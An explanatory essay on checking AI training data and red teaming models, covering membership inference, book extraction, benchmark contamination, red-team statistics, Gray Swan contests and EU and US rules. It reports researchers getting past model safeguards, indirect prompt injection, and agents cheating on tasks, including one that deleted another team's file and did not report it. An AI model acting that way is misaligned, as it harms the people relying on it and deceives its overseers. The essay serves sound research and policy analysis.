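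The usual objection, that nobody can prove a work is absent from trillions of tokens, is partly right. A provider can check whether it fetched a page from the illustrator's website, but it may have obtained a copy of her drawing from another site under another name. A sensible rule would accept a diligent search as a rebuttal rather than require certainty. Providers also fear a flood of speculative claims, but proof of use would not establish infringement, because a provider could still rely on fair use or the exception for text and data mining.

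Rebutting the presumption might mean revealing data, which brings back the trade-secret problem. Courts can solve much of this problem by keeping the evidence confidential. Advocate General Szpunar took a similar approach in a Belgian case unrelated to AI training. He advised that a country may require online platforms to give press publishers the information needed to work out payment, provided the information is limited to what is necessary and the publishers keep it confidential (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026)).

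The presumption is not law. Parliament's resolution is not binding, only the European Commission can normally propose EU legislation, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not include the presumption.

The TRAIN Act, which US senators introduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners request information about training material before suing. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work could ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the developer to hand over copies of the relevant material or records that identify it. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work, though the developer could rebut this.

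This would be far cheaper for the illustrator than discovery. It would also expose much less than a public list, because the records for 300 drawings reveal almost nothing about a provider's overall mix of data. The second premise of xAI's argument is therefore weakest here.

The main objection is that a clerk would issue the subpoena without a judge first weighing the evidence, so owners could send thousands on little more than suspicion. If each search took an engineer an hour, 100,000 requests would occupy about 50 people for a year. A provider with a good index could automate most of the searches, but a small developer might struggle. A modest fee or a limit on repeat requests would help. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

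## Finding training data that was not disclosed

Outsiders can check whether a provider trained a model on a particular work by looking for traces of the work in the model instead of suing. This works for some famous books and some large collections, but it shows little about whether most individual works were used.

### Membership inference

A membership inference test estimates whether a text was a "member" of a model's training data. For example, a food writer could use one to estimate whether a language model was trained on one of her recipes.

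1. She runs the recipe through the model and records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted each token. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss is some evidence of membership.
2. She allows for how predictable the recipe is, since "preheat the oven" has a low loss in almost any model. She can do this with a reference model whose developer did not use the recipe. If the loss is 2.5 in the reference model and 2.1 in the model under test, the recipe's score is 0.4.
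3. She calculates the same score for similar recipes that cannot have been in the training data, and uses these to set a threshold. If 1 in 100 of them scores above 0.3, a threshold of 0.3 has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.
4. Her recipe scores above the threshold, so the test is positive.

The other error rate is the share of members that the test misses. A lower threshold catches more members but produces more false alarms. The results also depend on the reference model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a common choice, a smaller model that has general language ability but has memorised very little.

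Most of a test's positives can be wrong even when its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a test flags 5 per cent of members and 1 per cent of non-members, and one text in ten is a member. Out of 10,000 texts, it flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 90 of the 9,000 non-members, so only 50 of its 140 positives, or about 36 per cent, are right. If one text in a hundred were a member, about 5 per cent would be right.

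A negative result barely lowers the chance that a text is a member of the training data. Of the 9,860 texts that test negative, 950 are members, so the chance falls only from 10 per cent before the test to 9.6 per cent after it.

### Why early results looked better

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, according to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025).

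Most of those studies treated texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that anyone can separate such texts without using the model, by checking whether each dates from before or after 2023. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, applied a simple word-count classifier to six evaluation datasets and found strong differences between supposed members and non-members in all of them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tried a well-known test on older Wikipedia articles that the model's developers had held back from training. The test still separated them from newer articles, so it was detecting the articles' age.

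Hayes and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the members at random. They trained more than 4,000 small models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web text. Each attack used 128 reference models, which nobody could afford to train for a modern commercial model. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions, and was 0.55 for the largest model. It rose to 0.8 for one model trained on the same data ten times. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently identified as members, 287 were not in the training data.

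A newer experiment used a model with a realistic training history. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with some new documents inserted. They had paired candidate documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The original OLMo model was a nearly perfect reference because its developers had trained it on the same data in the same order, without the insertions.

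After a single exposure, the model's predictions improved more for the inserted document than for its partner in 85 per cent of the main pairs. But the size of the improvement varied so much that it rarely showed whether a particular document had been in the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test identified 3.8 per cent of the documents the model had been trained on, and a refined version identified 8.8 per cent. Tests without a reference model did little better than chance.

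The test caught repeated texts much more often. It caught 6 per cent of scientific papers that the researchers inserted once and 79 per cent of those they inserted eight times, though the second figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Short, formulaic texts were also easier to catch. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught about half the posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

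The insertions also improved the model's predictions for similar documents that the researchers had left out. For scientific papers, this improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from inserting a particular paper. So the food writer could get a high score because the provider had trained on many other recipes like hers.

A good reference model would reduce some of these errors, but building one requires the provider's training recipe. Banaei and colleagues could use one because OLMo's developers publish their data. When a provider doesn't publish its data, an outsider would first have to reconstruct the same data she is trying to identify.

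### Pooling evidence and planting markers

Dataset inference tests a whole collection at once, so weak evidence from many texts can add up. Suppose a magazine pairs each of 400 published articles with a similar one it never published. If the provider used neither group, the published article should score higher in about 200 pairs, give or take 10. Chance alone would produce a count of 240 or more only about once in 30,000 tries.

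Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would give their test an 80 per cent chance of detecting training on a collection, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The test would need 87 pairs with a weaker reference, an earlier published checkpoint of the same model. These numbers are encouraging for publishers and for authors with a long back catalogue.

Unpublished texts that are comparable to the published ones are hard to find. A magazine's rejected drafts are probably worse written than the articles it printed, so a model may predict them less accurately even if it was never trained on the articles. As with the tests of model lineage, collecting more data does not correct for differences between the groups being compared.

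Most versions of dataset inference also need the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which commercial services often withhold. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a method that uses only the model's answers, but it excludes cases where the provider trained on less than half of the collection.

A copyright owner can solve the matching problem by planting marker texts in advance. She generates a set of random passages, publishes a randomly chosen subset inside her work and keeps the rest as controls. Because the choice is random, neither date nor style can explain a difference in scores between the two groups. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested marker texts by putting invented passages into books and training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. It could detect long passages repeated many times, with an AUC of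 0.75. That is too low for one marker to prove much, so an owner would want to plant several.

Providers can easily filter out exact repeats of a marker, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting copies that differ slightly from one another. Markers cannot help with works that a provider copied before the markers were added, and few novelists would want to print nonsense text in their books.

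### Extracting whole books

A model that reproduces pages of a book provides much stronger evidence. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) reports attempts in August and September 2025 to extract 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, from four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the initial request to continue a book's opening, but the researchers had to get round the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

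They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, and divided the total length of these passages by the length of the book. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of book extracted, % | Longest passage, words | Cost of continuing the text, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 6,658 | 119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 9,070 | 2.44 |
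| Grok 3 | 70.3 | 6,337 | 8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 821 | 1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures cannot be used to rank the companies. They also extracted more than 94 per cent of *1984* and of two public-domain books from Claude. Most of their other attempts yielded 10 per cent or less. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and could not extract it from any of them.

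Matches of this length are overwhelming evidence that the text was in the training data and that the model's weights encode it. Short matches are weaker evidence because a capable model can complete a common phrase without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced ten-token endings from articles outside its training data about 24 per cent as often as those from articles inside it. The usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words.

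Another study is disputed partly because of this minimum. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries, and reported that the models then reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from roughly 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. The summaries may also have given the models some of the books' wording, although Liu and colleagues removed five-word overlaps with the prompts.

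Cooper, who also co-wrote the study of the four commercial models, accepts that the longest passages, some hundreds of words long, are genuine extraction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models had memorised parts of these books, but not that they had memorised nearly all of them. Cooper published the criticism because current and prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the paper in court.

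Even undisputed extraction does not show where the provider got the book. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the extracted passages longer than 150 words and found no match for 90 per cent of them. Nearly all the books were in the pirate collections Books3 or Library Genesis. These findings suggest that the providers trained on full copies, not just quotations from websites. But a provider could have bought and scanned the books instead of downloading pirated copies, and that difference decided Anthropic's liability in *Bartz*.

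A provider may have trained on a text even if an attempt to extract it fails. GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* past the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues obtained more text when they started again from later chapters. Other training texts may be practically impossible to extract. Hayes and colleagues' test correctly identified 713 texts as training data, but extracting even the easiest of them would have taken more than 230,000 attempts.

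*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Lemley, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest models tested had not memorised most books, although Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter* and *1984* almost entirely. Extraction is therefore most likely to help writers of very famous books, which probably appear in the training data many times, and is unlikely to help the food writer.

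Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. After the 90 days, the method still worked on some of the systems. None of the AI companies discussed in The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) agreed to an interview.

In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. These statements are hard to reconcile with the extraction of nearly complete books, unless "copy" means something like a readable file. When The New York Times presented near-verbatim copies of its articles generated by GPT-4, OpenAI called such output "a rare bug" and said the newspaper had used deceptive prompts. How ordinary people use the product may affect whether a court finds infringement,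 but not whether the articles were in the training data. heise's *Autocomplete* reports that a German court ruled against OpenAI after finding that its model must have memorised song lyrics. OpenAI has appealed.

### Test questions in the training data

Undisclosed training data can also inflate benchmark scores if it includes the test questions. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60 per cent of 1,000 questions, but has memorised the answers to 200 of them. It will get about 200 + 0.6 × 800 = 680 right, or 68 per cent. A customer might choose it over a better model that scores 65 per cent without memorised answers.

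Outsiders can measure fairly well how much training on a benchmark's questions has raised a model's score by testing the model on new, similar questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a widely used benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many leading models showed little difference. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the original questions tended to drop more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. The comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the originals and have not entered training data themselves.

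### Questions that only the provider can answer

A customer who doubts a benchmark score can test the model on new questions without knowing what it was trained on, but a copyright owner needs to know what was in the training data. A test can sometimes show that her work was included, but no current test can show that it was absent. She also cannot learn from the model whether the provider bought the work, licensed it or took it from a pirate site, or whether her website had opted out before the crawler visited. If the provider distilled the model from another model, a memorised passage may have come from the other model's output. Only records can settle these questions, and the provider may need its suppliers' records as well as its own.

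Outside tests could still be useful for checking what a provider discloses. If a provider stated that it had not used Library Genesis, an independent examiner could compare the model's scores on a few hundred books from that collection with its scores on closely matched books from outside it. A clear difference would be a good reason to demand the underlying records. The test would require token probabilities and preferably an early checkpoint as a reference, but not access to the provider's training data.

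## Red teaming by the model provider

A provider has to red team its model to learn how the model behaves when somebody tries to misuse it, because even perfect records of the training data would not show this. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. In model red teaming, the target is the model itself, not a finished product built on it.

People often use the term for other kinds of checking too. The table applies the main ones to the clinic's chatbot.

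| Activity | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model red teaming | Looking for ways to make the model misbehave, and changing tactics as it responds | The provider's testers try to get dangerous advice about medicines |
| Benchmark | Giving every model the same fixed tasks | The model answers 1,000 pharmacy exam questions |
| Audit | Checking a firm's conduct against a standard | An examiner checks that the provider ran the tests it reported |
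| Bug bounty | Paying outsiders for each valid flaw they report | A pharmacist earns $500 for reporting a dangerous answer |
| Application test | Testing the finished product with its own data, software and permissions | The software firm checks whether one patient can see another's records |

Red teaming and benchmarking overlap, because an attack that works in red teaming often becomes a fixed item in a benchmark. Benchmarks are better for comparing models, since every model gets the same tasks, while red teaming is better at finding faults that nobody had thought to write a question about.

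### Faults in the model and faults in the product

Suppose a provider's training data included thousands of virology papers, and its model learned enough from them to help someone make a virus more infectious. The model normally refuses such requests, so a software firm that tries a few will see only refusals. The provider can test a "helpful-only" version, which it has trained to answer without refusing. This test shows what the model can do, and so how much harm could follow if an attacker got past the safeguards. The firm cannot run it unless the provider gives it such a version.

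Suppose the clinic's software lets the chatbot read the whole appointments database, when it should only read the logged-in patient's records. A patient asks when her neighbour is next due at the clinic, and the chatbot tells her. The clinic or its supplier could find this fault quickly, but the provider's red team could attack the model for a year without finding it, because it lies in a setting that the provider has never seen.

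Some faults need to be addressed by both the provider and the deployer. In an indirect prompt injection, material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page, hijacks the agent into working for an attacker. The provider can make the model harder to hijack, and the deployer can limit what a hijacked agent is able to do. Both need to test, since neither can be sure that the other's defence will work.

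### A campaign from start to finish

Suppose a provider wants to know whether its new model would help a biology graduate produce a dangerous virus. The provider starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, with what skills and resources, and for what purpose. Here the attacker has a biology degree, $20,000 and six months. The provider's virologists list 50 points at which such a person would probably get stuck, and count any answer that would get them past one as a failure. Red teaming based on this threat model will miss risks outside it, such as misuse by a state weapons programme or bad advice to a patient about warfarin.

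The provider then recruits 30 testers. Some are virologists, who can tell a correct answer from one that only sounds right. Others are good at getting round safeguards, which is a different skill. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on one public platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Some testers get the version customers will use, to check whether its safeguards hold, and others get the helpful-only version.

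Each tester makes and records 100 attempts on the customer version, for a total of 3,000. The records include unsuccessful attempts, which are needed to calculate a failure rate.

Answers are hard to grade because one that looks alarming may be useless if the science is wrong, while one that looks harmless may contain the one detail the attacker lacked. Large campaigns produce too much text for people to read, so testers often use another AI model as a first grader. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this when it looked for cheating in its own evaluations. It checked the automated monitor against examples that people had found by hand, but still described the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor could miss cases. In a similar review, NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported. Human confirmation removes false alarms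 but does not find cases the software missed.

Suppose the graders find 36 failures in the 3,000 attempts, a rate of 1.2 per cent. The provider can retrain the model to refuse such requests, filter its answers, restrict some features to vetted customers or delay the release. A filter strict enough to stop all 36 failures might also block a hospital virologist's ordinary questions, so the provider should measure how often the model refuses harmless requests before and after the change.

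The provider then has to test again. If the engineers have seen all 36 successful attacks and the retest only repeats them, a perfect score may just mean that the model has learned to refuse those 36. It is better to withhold half of the attacks from the engineers and have testers, some of them new, make fresh attempts.

The final report should give the threat model, the exact version tested, the access and time the testers had, the number of attempts, the grading rule, and the failures before and after the fix. The prompts that caused failures should go in a confidential annex.

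### What a clean result proves

Suppose the retest consists of 3,000 new attempts and none succeeds. This result supports a much weaker claim than "the model is now safe."

If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. At any higher rate, a clean run would be even less likely. So the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. (A convenient shortcut for clean runs is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.)

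At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. The testers would need about three million attempts without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day.

Even this bound assumes that the attempts are independent and that the grader catches every failure, and these assumptions often fail. If each of the 30 testers had one idea and tried 100 slight variations of it, the campaign was closer to 30 independent attempts than 3,000, and the bound is nearer 10 per cent. If the grader misses one failure in five, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent.

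The most important assumption is that real uses resemble the testers' attempts. Most users are not attacking the model, so their failure rate is probably much lower. Determined attackers may do much better than the testers. Suppose a forum post describes a method that no tester tried and that works half the time. If 2,000 people each tried it once in a day, it would produce about 1,000 failures, even if the tests had found none. A model may also behave differently when its inputs look like a test, which makes the results harder to interpret.

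Red teaming is good at showing that a model is unsafe but rather poor at showing that it is safe. One verified dangerous answer proves that the model can give it, whatever happened in the other 2,999 attempts. Red teaming can still support a decision to release a model if the provider has other defences, such as monitoring, against failures that the testers missed.

### Evidence from public competitions

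Most providers do not publish enough data to calculate rates like these, so some of the best public numbers come from competitions. Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh, has run them since September 2024. In the first contest, according to Kahn, open models from Chinese laboratories often failed within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but clever contestants could usually do it within about a day.

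Gray Swan (2025) describes a larger competition that it ran with the UK institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants attacked 22 models without being told which was which. They tried to make AI agents carry out 44 specified harmful behaviours, which the organisers released in four waves. The prizes totalled $171,800. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29.

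Two features of this design are worth copying. Hiding each model's identity prevents contestants from concentrating on a famous brand or looking up attacks already published against it. Specifying the behaviours in advance makes it easier to agree on what counts as a success. But the 62,000 successes probably represent fewer than 62,000 different faults, because contestants have good reason to reuse a method that works.

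A newer contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and covered 24 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, 100 attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰), and 15 attempts on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL would give an 84 per cent chance.

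Repeated attempts made a similar difference in Gray Swan's separate benchmark for indirect prompt injection. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed at 94.3 per cent for the same Nvidia model, 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A provider could report the per-attempt rate to look good, and a critic could choose the 15-attack rate instead, so a report should always say how many tries the attacker had.

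The tracker, which Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Testers give an agent a job and check whether it takes a forbidden shortcut. This is not strictly red teaming, because nobody attacks the agent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

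The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and each variant runs five times. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. The choice of scenarios is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. The order among the models that cheated least is less certain. Because the score is an average over all scenarios, 0.8 per cent is equivalent to cheating in one run out of five in a single scenario. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

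A model that does well on one of these tests may not do well on another. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, but Faisal reports that its Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent of runs. Resistance to prompt injection matters more to a firm choosing a model to read incoming email, while the cheating rate probably matters more to a firm that will leave an agent alone with its files overnight.

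Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties do not show that the results favour OpenAI, and Gray Swan publishes its data for every model. But outsiders cannot fully repeat the tests, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

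### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not set a minimum number of attempts or specify who should make them. Most of that detail is in the Code of Practice, and a provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

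The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyber-attacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation. The provider must also look for other systemic risks. The Code mentions red teaming only as an example method, alongside question sets and simulations. But it also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and tests of whether safeguards withstand attack, and a provider could hardly do both without some form of red teaming.

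The Code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and to test it with the kinds of tools it will have in use. Teams should include people with, for example, a relevant doctorate or three years of experience. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough time, and the Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

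Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is for a model that is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the provider must have no other reason to think it is more dangerous. A company could often use this exception for a smaller, cheaper version of its main model, but could not easily use it for its most capable model yet.

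The second exception is for a provider that searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then consider the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give it. This exception could matter a good deal if, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) states, few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. The large developers that belong to this industry body have an interest in that conclusion, though it may well be true.

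By the time of release, the provider must normally send the AI Office a Model Report. This contains all relevant test results, an account of how the testers got them, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. It also includes any available reports from external evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or an explanation of why there were none. For its most capable models, the provider must generally update the report at least every six months.

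The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops the provider from choosing flattering examples, but five is a small number. If 1.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, as in the virus campaign, five random samples would include a success only about 6 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when the risk is serious.

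The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses the Code's standards for external evaluators to compare eight developers. One is Meta, which declined to sign the Code in 2025, so the standards have some influence beyond the Code's signatories.

None of this would clearly have protected the clinic's patient. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also give bad advice about warfarin. Many providers do run medical evaluations, but Article 55 probably does not require them. Testing for ordinary harms to individuals still depends mostly on the provider's priorities and on the firms that build and run the product.

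### California, New York and government testers

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties. It does not prescribe red teaming or any other test. For each new frontier model, these developers must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally.

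SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes such as weapons or cyber-attacks. A developer could comply by accurately reporting that no outsider tested its model. The law relies more on embarrassment and a ban on false or misleading statements about these risks than on a required standard of testing.

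New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to repeat them. The rule would have been valuable and added fairly little work, since a developer that cannot repeat its own test has little reason to trust the result. Later amendments brought the act close to SB 53, which has no such rule.

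Governments also test some models themselves. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, access to major new models before and after release. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but was not releasing it to the public. So outsiders cannot check which tests it includes or what result would cause concern.

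The British institute depends on developers' cooperation. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter cited it as a model for recruiting technical staff, and noted that it had no regulation to enforce. In its first year, the institute concentrated on systems likely to match or exceed the state of the art.

The main advantage of government testers is their access to classified information. UK AISI argues that state bodies have a unique ability to assess risks to national security. A company's virologists may be unable to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, because the correct answer is classified. But the test results may have to stay secret too. Customers learn very little from being told that a government tested a model unless the government or the provider also discloses the findings.

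### Who answers for the risk inside the company

A red team can find a serious fault and still change nothing if nobody with authority has to respond. Suppose the team working on the virus campaign finds its 36 failures on a Monday, but the company plans to release the model on Friday and the head of product wants to keep that date. Commitment 8 of the Code concerns what should happen next.

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The table shows the arrangement under which it presumes that a larger company complies.

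| Responsibility | Who holds it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product, and managers under them | Get the fault fixed, or postpone the release |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product | Check the assessment and challenge a weak fix |
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | Ask whether the company's process is working |
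| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Check whether people followed the process, and tell the board |

The Code therefore makes the head of product, who wants to release the product, responsible for the risk. If only a safety team were responsible, the head of product could treat the risk as somebody else's problem. An executive with no stake in the release date monitors how the head of product handles it.

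The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how to interpret Commitment 8. It focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it considers most in need of clarification. It bases its interpretation on the text's wording, context and purpose, notes how the measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist. It adds that the provider must describe the allocation in its safety framework, which the AI Office receives. The office can therefore ask a named person why the provider released a model when it did.

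The other two measures cover resources and culture. The board must monitor whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A red team that waits behind the product team for computing time will make fewer attempts, so its failure to find problems is weaker evidence that the model is safe. The European Commission's signs of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

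These people all work for the provider or sit on its board, which is an obvious weakness. The Code tells a provider to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but the provider decides what is acceptable and can overrule a chief risk officer who objects to a release. The arrangement does make one person responsible for objecting and another for checking whether they did. This can help a regulator later, especially if the documents show that the company released the model despite an objection.

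### Vague terms, self-grading and thin reports

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues criticised the vagueness of red teaming. They compared real exercises and the research literature, and found little agreement on what the exercises were for, what the testers attacked, who the testers were or what anyone did with the results. They thought red teaming could be useful, but warned against offering it as the answer to every concern about AI safety.

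The criticism still applies to a statement such as "experts red-teamed the model before release", which could describe anything from two interns working for an afternoon to 30 virologists working for a month. It applies less to a report written under the Code, which must describe the tasks, scoring, access and resources. A legislature could fix much of the remaining problem by requiring these details whenever a company claims to have red-teamed a model.

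A related objection is that providers assess their own models. The provider writes the threat model, hires the testers, defines a failure and decides whether the fix is good enough, while a competitor may be about to release its own model. This can bias the result even if nobody lies. For example, a tired grader on the eve of a launch may well decide that a borderline answer was harmless.

The provider's own tests are indispensable because it has the most access to the model and can fix what it finds, but this does not show that internal tests are enough. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* supports bringing in outsiders because no single company has all the expertise it needs and the public is more likely to believe independent results.

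The Code requires external evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. It sets no limit on the share of income an evaluator may earn from one provider, although 2 per cent is presumably acceptable and 80 per cent is presumably not. Evaluators also need the provider's cooperation to get good access, and may hesitate to publish a harsh report if they want to be invited back. This pressure would be weaker if the regulator chose the evaluator, or at least approved the choice, but the regulator would need to know the field well and its involvement could delay releases.

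External evaluation also lacks common methods. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the absence of technical standards can lead to inconsistent research designs. Two competent evaluators could therefore test the same model and report quite different failure rates, perhaps because one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed fifteen. Such differences are a reason to report the test design in full, but they do little to justify doing without the second evaluator.

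The public usually sees much less than the AI Office does. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that companies ran many evaluations on their main models but gave limited information about their methods, often too little for outsiders to reproduce the results. Only some companies let third parties test their models before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Even a system card hundreds of pages long may omit the number of attempts behind a percentage.

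The Code may not change this. A provider has to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive information. Providers can reasonably keep the details of successful attacks confidential. But the number of attempts, the testers' hours, the version tested and the grading rule would help an attacker very little, and readers need them to interpret the result. Sharing such details with customers raises separate contractual and confidentiality questions.

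### Legal risks for outside testers

Many people who find serious faults in models have no agreement with the provider. They may be academics, journalists or ordinary users, and the terms of service often forbid what they do. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice has to ask for it, so her prompts look like those of someone who wants to cause harm, and the provider's automated systems may close her account halfway through the study. In the United States, she might also worry about laws against computer intrusion and bypassing technical protections.

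In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test AI models in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it protects them from losing their accounts. They argued that the companies' own access programmes were not a substitute, because a company could favour researchers it expected to be friendly.

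The main objection is that a malicious user could claim to be a researcher. This is a serious problem if the company has to decide in advance who is honest based on alarming prompts. It is less serious if independent bodies such as universities vet applicants for technical protection, or if suspended researchers can appeal. The legal promise is easier to give because it covers only people who followed the rules, which clearly excludes anyone who used a dangerous answer to hurt people.

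The Code contains a limited version of this safe harbour. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards. A model that is no riskier than one already assessed is again exempt. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. They normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after they learn of the findings.

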